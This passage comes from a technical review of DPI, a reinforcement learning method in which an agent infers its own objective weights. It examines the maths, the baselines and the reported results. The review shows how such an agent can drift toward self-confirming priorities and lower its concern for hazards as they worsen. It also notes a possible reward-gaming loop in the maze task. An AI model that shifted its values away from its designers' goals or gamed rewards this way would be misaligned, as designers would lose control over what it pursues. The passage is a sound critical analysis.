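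In the example, the critic predicted (3, −1, −2, −2, 3) and the return was (3, −1, −3, −2, 4). Ignoring the discounting, the advantages are −1 for fairness, +1 for the deadline and 0 for everything else. With the weights the agent chose, the total is −0.1 + 0.2 = 0.1, so cutting in went better than expected and the policy becomes more likely to do it under similar weights. With the weights from the encoder's mean, the total would be −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1, and the same outcome would count as a disappointment. (DPI also rescales the advantages before the update, which this example leaves out.)

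DPI updates its policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move in one update. DPI stops rewarding a change once an action's probability has risen or fallen by 20%. The critic learns equally from the error in its five separate predictions and the error in their weighted sum. Yang and colleagues use a similar pair of errors but shift gradually from the first to the second during training.

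De las Heras Molins and colleagues combine advantages in the same way, but they draw the weights at random from the whole range. DPI's weights come from the encoder, so if the encoder becomes confident too early, the policy stops training with other weights.

Training doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow the weights it is given either. De las Heras Molins and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the weight on an objective and the return the agent achieved on it. A value of 1 would mean that more weight always brings a higher return. In Tetris, the correlations were between 0.70 and 0.87, and when they switched the weights halfway through a game to favour rotating pieces, the agent soon began rotating them much more. In Snake, one objective had a correlation of −0.66, so the agent tended to do worse on it when its weight was higher.

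### Two extra losses

Cao and colleagues write that if the encoder is trained only to make ω·G large, the weights might oscillate, or the agent might exploit temporary fluctuations by shifting weight to whichever objective has just done well. They say people avoid this by adjusting their preferences smoothly and in line with feasible opportunities, and they add two losses to the encoder's training to imitate this.

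The direction-alignment loss compares the direction of the encoder's predicted weights with the direction of the return:

1 − (ω·G) / (|ω| |G|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so it is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are at right angles. For G = (3, −1, −3, −2, 4), the loss is 0.84 at the encoder's mean weights and 0.62 at the weights the agent acted on. Cao and colleagues intend this loss to discourage the agent from putting weight on objectives it can't currently achieve.

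Using the angle between ω and G removes fluctuations that scale all five returns equally. If every return doubles, ω·G doubles too, but the angle stays the same. A brief jump in a single objective's return still changes the direction of G, and the loss then pulls the weights towards that objective.

The self-consistency loss is the squared distance between the encoder's predicted weights and the weights the agent selected from its eight draws:

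|ω_pred − ω̂|²

Cao and colleagues argue that if the agent keeps selecting similar weights, the encoder should learn to predict them directly. This reduces the mismatch between the weights the encoder predicts and those the policy acts on. In the example, the two sets of weights differ by 0.1 on fairness and 0.1 on the deadline, so the loss is 0.02.

Each loss covers a single step, so neither compares the current weights with the previous ones. An encoder could therefore swing between two extremes with little penalty, as long as the returns and the selected weights swung too. Any smoothness has to come from elsewhere, such as the prior or the overlap between consecutive windows, which share two of their three states. Penalizing changes in the weights would address oscillation more directly. Ashwood and colleagues did something similar for their mice by assuming that the weights changed in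 small random steps.

The self-consistency loss is also very weak. Its coefficient is 0.01, compared with 0.1 for direction alignment, so in the example it adds 0.0002 to the total, while direction alignment adds 0.084.

### The full training loop

Liu and colleagues criticise DPI for not clearly defining its objectives and priors, and for having no public code. This is only partly fair, because Cao and colleagues specify the prior and the training bound, and their paper links to a code repository. But they present a single combined loss, while their algorithm updates the encoder separately from the policy and critic. Neither the loss nor the algorithm includes the 0.1 multiplier on the KL term. The loop below follows the algorithm and uses the values in the paper's list of settings.

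1. The encoder takes the last three states and outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each objective's score.
2. The agent draws eight sets of scores and converts each to weights with the softmax.
3. The critic predicts a vector return for each set, and the agent keeps the weights with the highest ω·V.
4. The policy takes the current state and those weights, and the agent samples an action. It stores the state, weights, action and rewards.
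5. The agent repeats steps 1 to 4 until it has a batch of 1,024 steps.
6. For every step in the batch, it calculates the vector return and the advantage on each objective, then combines the advantages using the weights it had chosen at that step.
7. It updates the policy with PPO and trains the critic to predict the returns more accurately.
8. Holding the returns fixed, it updates the encoder to raise the training bound and lower the two extra losses.
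9. It collects a new batch with the updated networks and continues for 150,000 steps in total, or roughly 150 updates.

For the maze task, this takes about 15 minutes on one graphics card. The early updates are the riskiest, because the critic is still inaccurate and the encoder is learning from unreliable returns. Cao and colleagues rely on the prior to keep the weights from becoming extreme early on. They report that the weights specialised gradually as the critic improved, with no systematic early collapse onto a single set of priorities.

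## Does inferring the weights help when conditions change?

Cao and colleagues tested DPI in three simulated environments where sudden events interrupt an episode. In the first, the food queue, these events are arrival bursts, service slowdowns and energy shocks. Success means getting the food.

The second is a maze, which the agent sees as an image. It starts in the bottom-left corner and has 200 steps to reach the top-right one. It gains a point for each move towards the goal and loses one for every step. It also loses points for hazards and energy use, and gets a bonus for arriving before the deadline. An event can cut the remaining time by 30%, add a new region of hazards or double the energy each step uses, and several events can occur in the same episode.

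The third is a modified version of HalfCheetah, a standard simulation of a running robot. In this version, the robot trades speed against effort and energy. It faces the energy droughts and speed surges mentioned earlier, plus deadline shocks that halve its remaining time.

Cao and colleagues ran 200 evaluation episodes for each of ten random seeds. They report the return (the average total reward per episode), the success rate, and the "post-shift performance" (the average reward over the first one to eight steps after an event).

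The return is a weighted sum whose weights apparently stay fixed. One agent in the paper's appendix trains directly on this measure, using constant "evaluation" weights that the designers give it. So after an energy shock, energy and fairness still count toward the return as they did before. The experiments therefore test whether changing its own weights helps an agent reach a fixed goal in new circumstances, not whether it can discover that the goal has changed.

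### The main comparison

| Method | How it sets the weights | Queue return | Queue success | Maze return | Maze success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | No weights | −24.24 | 17.25% | −223.55 | 0.00% |
| Fixed | Constant, favouring progress and the deadline | −4.19 | 10.05% | 16.15 | 1.12% |
| Random switching | Redrawn at random | −4.29 | 11.43% | −23.66 | 0.01% |
| Heuristic | By hand, one setting per type of event | −1.60 | 10.05% | −3.65 | 0.00% |
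| Envelope | By rules that depend on the event | −3.54 | 25.10% | 10.36 | 0.01% |
| DPI with Q-learning | Inferred | 3.74 | 29.09% | 27.35 | 42.94% |
| DPI with PPO | Inferred | 10.34 | 39.95% | 30.16 | 59.04% |

DPI comes first on every measure in this table. The gap is largest in Maze, where DPI reaches the goal in 59% of episodes, compared with about 1% for the agent with fixed weights. Cao and colleagues report a 191.1% lead for DPI over Envelope in Maze return. The agent with fixed weights earned more than Envelope, and DPI's lead over that agent is 87%.

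The baselines are weak, though. In Queue, an agent that acts at random gets food more often than three of the four baselines with weights. The difference may be noise, since the paper gives the random agent's success rate as 17.25 ± 10.42, a range that includes the rates of all three baselines.

The paper's error margins are hard to interpret. It reports ±0.10 percentage points for DPI's success rate in Maze, but its formula for a 95% confidence interval would give about ±6.8 points for 200 episodes at that success rate, and ±2.2 points for all 2,000. Small differences between methods may therefore be less reliable than they appear from the reported margins.

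The methods also use different learning algorithms. Envelope uses Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, while the best version of DPI uses PPO. When both use Q-learning, DPI's lead in Queue success shrinks from 15 points to 4, and the ranges overlap (29.09 ± 5.33 for DPI, 25.10 ± 6.01 for Envelope). Most of the lead in Queue depends on PPO. In Maze, DPI is far ahead with either algorithm.

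### Agents trained directly on the measures

The appendix adds three stronger baselines, all trained with PPO.

| Method | Queue return | Queue success | Maze return | Maze success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on return | 15.01 | 0.98% | 85.55 | 0.05% |
| Trained only on success | −5.64 | 46.91% | −15.28 | 61.13% |
| Detailed hand-written rules | 14.41 | 49.27% | 40.33 | 62.92% |
| DPI with PPO | 10.34 | 39.95% | 30.16 | 59.04% |

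DPI is third in every column of the table, so two of the three baselines have higher success rates. The table also contains no post-shift results. Yet according to the main text, DPI "still yields superior post-shift performance and success rate" against these baselines. The appendix also describes DPI's return as comparable to that of the agent trained on return, although in Maze DPI's return is about a third as high.

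The agent trained only on success poses the biggest problem for the case for DPI. It receives 1 point if it succeeds and 0 otherwise, so it has no weights to adjust. It succeeds more often than DPI in both environments, although Cao and colleagues write that without dynamic preference adjustment "the agent rarely succeeds". A policy whose inputs include its energy and the time remaining can change its behaviour after an event while its objective stays the same.

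The same point applies to an experiment in the appendix, in which Cao and colleagues trained policies with many different fixed weights in Queue, some under normal conditions and some under the conditions that follow an event. The best available trade-offs differed between the two, and they conclude that no fixed set of weights is robust across both. But each policy was trained for only one set of conditions, so the experiment doesn't show how well a single policy with fixed weights would do if it had trained on both and could respond to the length of the queue.

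DPI offers a compromise between return and success. It does reasonably well on both, whereas the agent trained on return almost never succeeds and the one trained on success has a negative return. The two measures seem to reward quite different behaviour in Maze, possibly because the maze gives a point for every move towards the goal and the paper lists no penalty for moving away. An agent could collect points by stepping back and forth, though Cao and colleagues don't report whether the agent trained on return did this. They also don't test an agent trained on a mixture of return and success, which would be the natural comparison for DPI.

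The agent with detailed hand-written rules, which Cao and colleagues call the "Dense Oracle", has a better average than DPI on both measures. It is told when events happen and updates its weights at every step, for example raising the weight on the deadline as time runs out. Its Queue results vary so much (49.27 ± 15.40 for success) that its lead there could be due to chance. In Maze, DPI comes within four points of the Dense Oracle's success rate without being told about events, which is probably DPI's best result in the paper.

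Hand-written rules don't always work so well. The Heuristic baseline also uses them, with one setting per type of event, and it never reached the goal in Maze. If good rules are hard to write, learning the weights could save a designer a lot of trial and error.

### The running robot

In HalfCheetah, the Envelope baseline uses PPO too, so the learning algorithm no longer explains the difference.

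| Method | Return | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Envelope with PPO | 13.52 ± 9.89 | 53.28 ± 12.00% |
| DPI with PPO | 42.10 ± 6.25 | 81.00 ± 1.00% |
| Detailed hand-written rules | 66.95 ± 5.78 | 99.98 ± 0.01% |

DPI clearly beats Envelope, but the hand-written rules succeed almost every time. According to the main text, DPI "matches or surpasses strong fixed-preference and oracle baselines" here, but in the table it is well behind the oracle, and there is no row for fixed weights.

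It is also unclear how DPI could respond to the events in this environment, which change the time remaining, the energy that movement uses and the reward for speed. As Cao and colleagues describe the setup, the encoder receives only observations of the robot's posture and motion, not rewards, so none of its input indicates that an event has occurred. DPI's lead over Envelope may instead come from weights that suit a typical episode better, or that depend on how the robot is moving.

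The definition of success is unclear as well. The robot gets a bonus for reaching a "goal state", but the paper's list of ways an episode can end doesn't include reaching one.

### Does DPI recover faster after an event?

In a graph for Queue, DPI has the highest reward in the steps after an event, fixed weights do moderately well, and Heuristic and Envelope stay low. Cao and colleagues claim in their abstract that DPI performs better after shifts in all three environments, but they report only return and success for HalfCheetah.

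Post-shift performance is also a poor measure of adaptation. An agent that gets more reward than other agents before a shift will tend to get more afterwards, even if it doesn't respond to the shift at all. Comparing each agent's reward just before and after the shift would separate adaptation from this earlier advantage.

The weights themselves provide more direct evidence. Cao and colleagues show three Maze episodes in which DPI's weights and behaviour change together. The agent takes a shorter route after a deadline shock, avoids hazards after a hazard surge, and moves less during an energy drought. They also measured how closely the direction of the weights matched that of the current rewards. This alignment was positive for DPI and rose sharply after events, while it was negative for the random, heuristic and envelope baselines. But DPI's direction-alignment loss trains the encoder to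 match its weights to the returns, so high alignment mostly confirms that the training worked and doesn't establish that the new weights were right.

### Ablations and stability

Cao and colleagues removed the prior term, the direction-alignment loss and the self-consistency loss in turn. Each removal lowered the average reward in the eight steps after an event.

These tests omit the two variants most relevant to whether inference helps. One would act on the encoder's mean weights instead of choosing among eight draws. The other would give the policy the encoder's summary of recent states directly, without first inferring weights. If the second variant did as well as DPI, the benefit would come from having a memory rather than from inferring the weights.

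They also varied the strength of the two extra losses in Queue.

| Change from the default | Return | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.34 | 39.95% |
| Self-consistency halved | 10.84 | 38.57% |
| Self-consistency doubled | 9.55 | 35.85% |
| Direction alignment halved | 9.70 | 30.43% |
| Direction alignment doubled | 8.85 | 36.93% |

Halving direction alignment lowers success by 9.5 points, more than three times the default's stated margin of ±2.75, although the paper reports that every setting stays within one standard deviation of the default. Success is still higher than for any baseline in the main comparison, so DPI doesn't depend on one exact setting, but it is more sensitive than the paper suggests. The table doesn't cover β, which sets how strongly returns count as evidence, or intermediate strengths of the prior.

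Return also depends on how much history the encoder gets. It drops a lot when the encoder gets only the current state, and levels off at about nine states. Cao and colleagues used three in Queue and Maze to save computation, so DPI might have done better with a longer window.

A longer window isn't always better if the weights keep moving. Bui and Huynh (2026), in *BECON*, derive a limit on the average error of weights inferred from the last L steps:

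error ≤ A/√L + (L + 1)ρ/√2

Here A reflects how noisy the evidence is, and ρ is the fraction of the way the true weights move towards a new random target at each step. As the window gets longer, the first term falls because the noise averages out, while the second rises because older steps reflect weights that no longer apply. The best length is roughly proportional to (A/ρ)^(2/3), so if the weights drift eight times as fast, the best window is a quarter as long. DPI's return levels off instead of falling, perhaps because its recurrent network can learn to ignore old states.

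The learning curves show that training is stable. Cao and colleagues paused training in Queue every 5,000 steps to run 200 test episodes. Across ten seeds, return and success rose smoothly and then levelled off.

We can learn little from this about stability after training. When the networks are frozen, as in these tests, the weights depend only on the last few states and some random sampling, so they can jump around but can't drift slowly over months. An agent that keeps learning during deployment could drift, but the paper doesn't test one. It also doesn't report results for a type of event absent from training, so we don't know whether DPI would infer sensible weights in an unfamiliar crisis.

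Research on agents that learn continuously has a similar gap. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) discusses work in which an agent adapts as its set of objectives grows. The agent is given its weights, which leaves "preference inference from experience untested".

### Evidence from other systems

Liu and colleagues criticised DPI, and Bui and Huynh cite it, but neither group reports running it. Their experiments do show whether the general pattern holds elsewhere.

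Liu and colleagues' agent learns its weights by trying to survive on a 3×3 grid with a fruit tree and a box of batteries. It survived an average of 14.97 steps, compared with 12.88 for the best fixed weights. A hand-written rule that prioritised energy while any batteries remained averaged 14.53 steps, but a rule based on the agent's current energy averaged only 11.81. An agent trained purely to survive did best, averaging 16.00 steps.

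As with DPI, learned weights did better than the fixed-weight baselines, hand-written rules varied in quality, and an agent trained directly on the measure did better than the one that adjusted its weights. Liu and colleagues say this is because the weight-adjusting agent can only choose among behaviours that its frozen policy already knows. However, it does more to meet its other objectives, collecting 1.37 fruits per game against 0.09 for the agent trained only to survive.

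Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested changing reward weights on a real four-legged robot. The robot carries loose boxes over slopes and steps without sensors for the boxes, and has to balance moving well against keeping them in place. The researchers trained a policy on random weights, then froze it and trained a second network to set the weights from the robot's own motion. Across eight real-world tasks, the robot succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 67.5% for a robot trained on a single reward with fixed weights.

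This is encouraging for changing weights in general, and the robot also handled a stack of three boxes after training with only two. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because training the variable-weight policy took twice as many simulated robots as training the baseline. The system also has a safeguard that DPI lacks, a penalty on large changes between consecutive weights that relaxes when the robot's commands or posture change quickly.

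Bui and Huynh come closest to testing inference itself. In their simulations, the true weights drift during an episode and the agent never sees them directly. It gets a possibly inaccurate statement of the weights, which it can correct using its recent history. They score the agent by the true weights at every step, so it loses points for following outdated priorities. On all eight drifting tasks, their method outscored three methods designed to take the weights as given.

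But it also did best when the weights stayed fixed, so some of its advantage doesn't come from tracking change. On a simulated four-legged robot with two objectives, its lead over the next-best method was 9% with fixed weights and 8% with drifting ones. With five objectives, the lead grew from 7% to 17%. The scores for fixed and drifting weights aren't directly comparable, but the five-objective result is what we would expect if inference helped, and the two-objective result suggests that inference adds little on some tasks.

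## Does exploring value weights lead an agent to want whatever it already gets?

Bui and Huynh's simulations had true weights for the agent to find, and the agent lost points when it got them wrong. DPI has no true weights to find. In Cao and colleagues' environments, an action has the same effects whatever the weights are. Suppose one agent should care mostly about safety and another mostly about speed. If they take the same path through the maze, they get the same returns, and DPI infers the same weights for both.

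Those weights depend on which objectives have gone well, because DPI's likelihood counts a high return under a set of weights as evidence for that set.

### More harm, less concern about harm

Take an agent with two objectives, making progress and avoiding hazards, and returns of 3 and −4. If h is the weight on hazards, the weighted return is 3(1 − h) − 4h, or 3 − 7h. This is highest when h is zero, so only the prior keeps the agent from ignoring hazards completely. With β = 1, the log of the posterior (leaving out a constant) is

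3 − 7h − d²/4, where d = ln((1 − h)/h)

Here d is the gap between the two hidden scores, and the last term is the prior's penalty for unequal scores.

| Weight on hazards, h | Weighted return | Prior penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.90 | −0.18 | 0.72 |
| 0.147 | 1.97 | −0.77 | 1.20 |
| 0.05 | 2.65 | −2.17 | 0.48 |

The peak is at 0.147. If the hazard return worsens to −8, the weighted return becomes 3 − 11h and the peak falls to 0.108, so the agent cares less about the hazards when they hurt it more.

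Only the difference between the two returns matters, so returns of 10 and 3 would also give the second objective a weight of 0.147, even though the agent is doing well on both.

The direction-alignment loss has the same effect. As long as one return is positive, this loss is lowest when every objective with a negative return has zero weight. In the maze, the rewards for time, hazards and energy are never above zero, so the loss always favours lower weights on all three. Cao and colleagues' hand-written Dense Oracle instead raises the hazard weight in proportion to hazard intensity.

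### Why did the agent avoid more hazards?

After hazards surged in the maze, Cao and colleagues' agent took a detour to avoid them. This seems to contradict the calculation, but there are several ways to reconcile the two.

The simplest explanation is that the policy's input is an image of the maze that shows the hazards, so it can steer around a new hazard region without any change in its weights.

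The weight may also have risen because the agent was already being careful. The likelihood uses the returns the agent actually gets, including the effects of its own response. If it avoids the new region so well that its hazard return improves from −4 to −1, the peak moves up to 0.21. In this case, the higher weight results from the caution and doesn't explain it.

How a weight changes also depends on the returns for the other objectives. A detour takes time, and if the time return falls more than the hazard return, weight can shift from time to hazards.

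One more explanation works for energy droughts but not for hazard surges. When the weight h falls from 0.147 to 0.108, the progress the agent would give up to avoid one unit of harm falls from 0.17 to 0.12. If each step into a hazard did twice as much harm, the agent would give up 0.24 to avoid such a step, so it would be more careful despite the lower weight. Each step does use twice as much energy in a drought, but a hazard surge adds hazardous cells without changing the harm each one does.

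One could test which explanation is right by freezing the weights just before a surge and checking whether the agent still takes the detour. Cao and colleagues describe the reweighting as consistent with the context, but they don't give figures for the hazard weight. We can learn little about caution from the rise in alignment between weights and rewards after events, because putting weight on an objective that is currently losing the agent points lowers the alignment.

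### Policies that confirm themselves

The circularity is easiest to see when an agent has a few distinct options. Suppose it can follow one of three policies, with returns of (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 8). Under equal weights, these are worth 5, 6 and 4, so the compromise policy, (6, 6), is best. The table shows what the agent would infer from following each policy if it used DPI's likelihood and prior.

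| Return the agent gets | Most probable weights | Best policy under those weights |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (0.88, 0.12) | (10, 0) |
| (6, 6) | (0.50, 0.50) | (6, 6) |
| (0, 8) | (0.13, 0.87) | (0, 8) |

Whichever policy the agent starts with, it infers weights that make that policy the best choice. Its final priorities depend on where it began.

DPI's way of choosing among the weights it explores makes the problem worse, even though trying other weights might seem to solve it by leading the agent to try other policies.

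### Choosing the weights that score highest

DPI keeps whichever of its eight draws scores highest by its own weights. Imagine that the agent could consider every possible set of weights and that its forecasts were perfect. It would compare these scores:

| Weights | (10, 0) | (6, 6) | (0, 8) | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 10 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 7.5 | 6 | 2 | 7.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
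| (0.25, 0.75) | 2.5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

The highest score is 10, so the agent settles on (1, 0) and stops caring about the second objective.

This happens whatever the returns are. Each policy's score is linear in the weights, so its score at any mixture is a weighted average of its scores at the corners, where one objective has all the weight. That average can't be higher than the policy's score at its best corner. The best achievable score is the highest score any policy gets at each set of weights, so it is convex, and no mixture can beat the best corner.

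The corner the agent settles on depends only on which objective can reach the largest number. If a designer changed the units of the second objective so that its values doubled, (0, 8) would become (0, 16) and the agent would settle on (0, 1) instead, even though a change of units has no bearing on what matters.

DPI can't move straight to a corner, because it chooses among eight draws from the encoder's distribution, but the bias can still be strong. Suppose the encoder's output matches the prior, so it is centred on equal weights and each score has a standard deviation of 1. The compromise is the best policy when the first weight is between 0.25 and 0.6, which is true of 39% of draws. DPI chooses the compromise only if all eight draws fall in that range, and the chance of that is less than one in a thousand. If the encoder is more confident, with standard deviations of 0.5, the chance is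 still only about 3.5%.

The chosen weights also affect training, because the agent collects its next returns while acting on them and the self-consistency loss pulls the encoder towards them. The prior pulls towards equal weights, so the agent may stop short of the corner. A slow drift towards a corner would look the same as the gradual specialisation that Cao and colleagues observed during training.

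### Keeping the judge fixed

The envelope operator from Yang and colleagues, on which Cao and colleagues base their selection rule, avoids this problem by keeping the scoring weights fixed. It looks for

max over a and ω′ of ω·Q(s, a, ω′)

where Q is the predicted vector return of taking action a in state s and then behaving as if the weights were ω′. DPI's rule has no fixed ω:

max over ω′ of ω′·V(s, ω′)

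In the three-policy example, suppose an agent has so far learned to get only (0, 8) under equal weights, but has found (6, 6) while practising with other weights. The envelope operator uses (6, 6) to update the agent's behaviour under equal weights, because it is worth 6 there and (0, 8) is worth only 4. The agent may also have found (10, 0), but that is worth only 5 under equal weights.

Yang and colleagues proved that, in the idealised case, repeated updates of this kind converge to the best achievable value for every set of weights. Their proof covers how to optimise for given weights and doesn't justify using the same scores to choose the weights.

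An agent can also use a fixed set of weights to score behaviours while it is acting. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* describes GPI-PD, an algorithm that considers behaviours learned under many weights but scores them all by the weights the user asked for. DPI could do something similar by scoring its eight candidates with the encoder's mean weights.

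### Other ways to sample weights

Thompson sampling is a common way to explore under uncertainty. An agent draws one possibility at random from its posterior, acts as if it were true, and updates on the result. The table compares it with the two selection rules, again using draws from DPI's prior and perfect forecasts.

| Rule | Chooses (10, 0) | Chooses (6, 6) | Chooses (0, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
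| Thompson sampling, one draw | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Eight draws, each judged by its own weights | about 90% | under 0.1% | about 10% |
| Eight draws, all judged by equal weights | 2% | 98% | under 0.1% |

In Thompson sampling, the agent tries each policy with a probability equal to the probability it assigns to that policy being the right one, so a high score doesn't make a set of weights more likely to be selected.

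But fair sampling isn't enough if the feedback is circular. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a related algorithm that draws a plausible reward function, finds the best policy for it, and re-estimates the reward from new preference data. If the draw was wrong, the new data can correct the estimate. A DPI agent that switched to Thompson sampling would still learn only from its returns. If it drew weights that favour (10, 0) and then got (10, 0), it would treat that return as more evidence for those weights.

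Cao and colleagues' random-switching baseline picks weights without using returns, which avoids the circularity, but its agent almost never reached the maze's goal. A likely reason is that the agent kept changing priorities before it could finish anything. The agent with fixed weights rarely reached the goal either, so the test doesn't show that random weights are useless in general.

Random weights are more useful for practice, and weight-conditioned policies usually train on them. In *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hung and colleagues (2026) also train their agent on rewards that no set of weights would produce, which helps it generalise when it has seen only a few sets. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) trains language models with random weights written into the prompt. In these designs, the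 agent explores weights to build its abilities, and someone else decides what it should do.

### Treating what happened as what was wanted

Hindsight relabelling, the training shortcut that replaces requested weights with achieved ones, provides some direct evidence of what happens when an agent learns as if its results were its goals. DPI doesn't use this shortcut, but its encoder also learns to favour weights that match the agent's returns, and the policy then trains on those weights.

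*On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of relabelling in 36 combinations of algorithms and simulated control tasks. It identifies a problem with the standard version, which changes negative returns to zero before calculating the new weights. An objective whose returns are always negative can therefore never get any weight. On the four tasks with such an objective, between 86% and 100% of the new weights were either all on one objective or exactly equal. In one task with a simulated four-legged robot, correcting this problem removed all the harm from relabelling.

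Even with the correction, relabelling made performance worse in 19 of the 36 combinations and better in one. Where performance got worse, the agent lost more than a tenth of its usual performance on an average of 69% of possible weights. It often still did well near the trade-offs it had already achieved. The networks that predict returns had smaller errors on relabelled experience in 34 of the 36 combinations, so accurate predictions did not mean that the agent was learning the right thing.

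The agent in *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Shianifar, Schukat and Mason, 2026) covered a wider range of trade-offs in five of six tasks, and its average score across different weights rose in four. In a simulated humanoid task, that average rose from 323 to 1,613.

The difference may lie in how much of the original information each method keeps. Shianifar and colleagues add relabelled copies to the stored experience and keep the originals, and some of the copies have weights close to the requested ones. In the other study, relabelling half of the experience did no harm on a two-objective hopping task, but relabelling all of it severely harmed performance. Blending three quarters requested weights with one quarter achieved weights restored normal performance in 16 of the 19 harmed cases. This explanation is tentative because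 the studies also differ in training length and number of runs, but it suggests that an agent can safely learn from the weights it achieved as long as it also keeps a record of the requested ones.

### Agents that learned to like grey walls

In *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn their preferences purely from experience. These preferences are for situations rather than weights on objectives, but they come from a similar loop. An agent starts with no preferences. Each time it encounters a kind of situation, it adds to a count for that kind, and it comes to prefer situations with higher counts. When it plans, it balances seeking preferred situations against learning something new.

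Sajid and colleagues tested this in a reward-free grid world of ice, holes and goals. The layout either stayed fixed or changed every 40, 20, 10 or 1 steps (labelled 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% volatility). They measured exploration by how far an agent's path in one episode was from its paths in other episodes.

When the layout was fixed, the agents kept to a small patch of the grid and became increasingly confident that they liked it. When the layout was somewhat volatile, they encountered more kinds of situation, stayed unsure of their preferences and continued to explore. Exploration peaked at 50% volatility. When the layout changed at every step, the agents again explored less, and each went straight to one of two favourite places, depending on where it started.

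The comparison with the fixed layout is flawed because only agents in the changing layouts started episodes in different places, which makes their paths differ even without exploration. The fall in exploration between 50% and 100% volatility doesn't have this problem. Agents without learned preferences also explored more when the layout changed, so some of the increase came from ordinary curiosity.

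In a second experiment, three agents moved around a 3D room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. They developed a strong preference for looking at the walls, which were common and easy to predict, and often stayed where they were when they started next to one. Sajid and colleagues attribute this partly to how quickly the agents built up experience of grey walls and how few other situations there were.

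In another version of the grid world, agents discarded old preferences after five episodes, and they continued to explore even when the layout was fixed. Forgetting keeps an agent from getting stuck, but it doesn't make the next preference any better founded than the last.

Sajid and colleagues warn that removing the reward also removes the designer's only clear way to tell the agent what to do. They say their method would be unsuitable for systems that people need to control, such as autonomous vehicles. DPI gives the designer more control, because the designer chooses the objectives and their units, but each objective's weight still depends on the agent's experience.

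### What people's choices add

In the models of human choice behind DPI's likelihood, the evidence is that a person picked one option over others:

p(choice | ω) = exp(β ω·G of the chosen option) ÷ (sum of exp(β ω·G) over all the options)

DPI keeps only the numerator of this fraction. To see what this loses, suppose a person chooses (6, 6) over (10, 0) and (0, 8), with β = 1.

| Weights | Top of the fraction | Bottom of the fraction | Probability of choosing (6, 6) |
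|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 403 | 22,431 | 2% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 403 | 606 | 67% |
| (0, 1) | 403 | 3,385 | 12% |

The choice is strong evidence that the person cares about both objectives, because someone who cared about only one would probably have chosen differently. But DPI would learn nothing from the choice, because the numerator is the same for all three sets of weights.

Inferring weights from choices also gives a sensible result in the hazard example. Suppose a person makes a trip that returns 3 for progress and −4 for hazards, when they could have stayed at home for a return of (0, 0). If they chose well, their hazard weight is below 3/7, or about 0.43. When the hazards worsen to −8, they stay at home, so the weight is above 3/11, or about 0.27. A constant weight such as 0.35 fits both choices.

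However, restoring the missing part of the formula wouldn't fix DPI. The agent's choices come from the weights it has just adopted, so at best it would infer those weights again. A person's choices are informative because their preferences don't come from the system that is trying to learn them.

In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) trained robots on people's comparisons of different ways to do a task. One user in a driving simulation preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, which nobody could have inferred from the returns alone. When users checked what the robots had learned in a test with rewards that change over time, most gave high ratings to driving that followed the learned rewards and the lowest ratings to driving that followed random ones.

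*Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends learning from comparisons to several objectives and reports results about as good as those of a method that knows the true rewards. Comparisons go out of date when preferences drift, so the method in *Right Now, Wrong Then* gives more weight to recent ones.

### Sour grapes

People can also come to want whatever they already get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, meaning one that has unintentionally changed to fit what is possible. He contrasts it with deliberately shaping one's own desires.

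Elster criticized the idea that a society does well if it satisfies people's wants. If people stop wanting what they can't have, their wants may be satisfied only because they have so few options. The same objection applies to judging an agent by its own inferred weights. In the hazard example, the agent gets returns of 3 and −4. Its weighted return is −0.5 under equal weights and 1.97 under the weights it infers, but it has hit the same number of hazards in both cases.

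Cao and colleagues see this kind of adjustment as a strength and designed the direction-alignment loss to encourage it. They cite psychological research on giving up unattainable goals, in which Wrosch and colleagues found in 2003 that people who could let go of such goals and take up new ones tended to report higher well-being. Someone who keeps training for a career that an injury has made impossible may waste years they could have spent on something else.

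But a person can give up a goal without deciding it was worthless. A pianist with an injured hand can stop practising, still think playing is worthwhile, and start again if the hand heals. An agent with fixed weights does this automatically. If the second objective in the three-policy example becomes unattainable, the returns change from (10, 0), (6, 6) and (0, 8) to (10, 0), (6, 0) and (0, 0). An agent with equal weights switches to the first policy straight away and goes back to the second policy when the second objective becomes attainable again.

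An agent that infers its weights also switches to (10, 0), but it then concludes that its weights are (0.88, 0.12). When the second objective becomes attainable again, these weights still favour (10, 0), by 8.8 to 6, so the agent does not switch back.

The case for lowering the weight is stronger for people than for agents, because people may find it painful or distracting to keep caring about something they can't have. An agent that uses a weighted sum doesn't have this problem, since an objective that no action can affect adds the same amount to every option. The case is even weaker for harms such as hazards, which the agent can often avoid.

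DPI could in principle recover, because its encoder reads recent states and could learn to raise the weight when the second objective looks attainable. But it would need training experience in which pursuing that objective led to good results, and an agent that keeps choosing (10, 0) gets very little of that experience.

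## How does a prior anchor limit change?

In the hazard example, only the prior kept the agent's weight on hazards above zero. A prior anchor pulls inferred weights towards a starting distribution or reference point. How much protection it gives depends on where it is, how hard it pulls, and whether it moves as the agent changes.

### Anchored to equal weights

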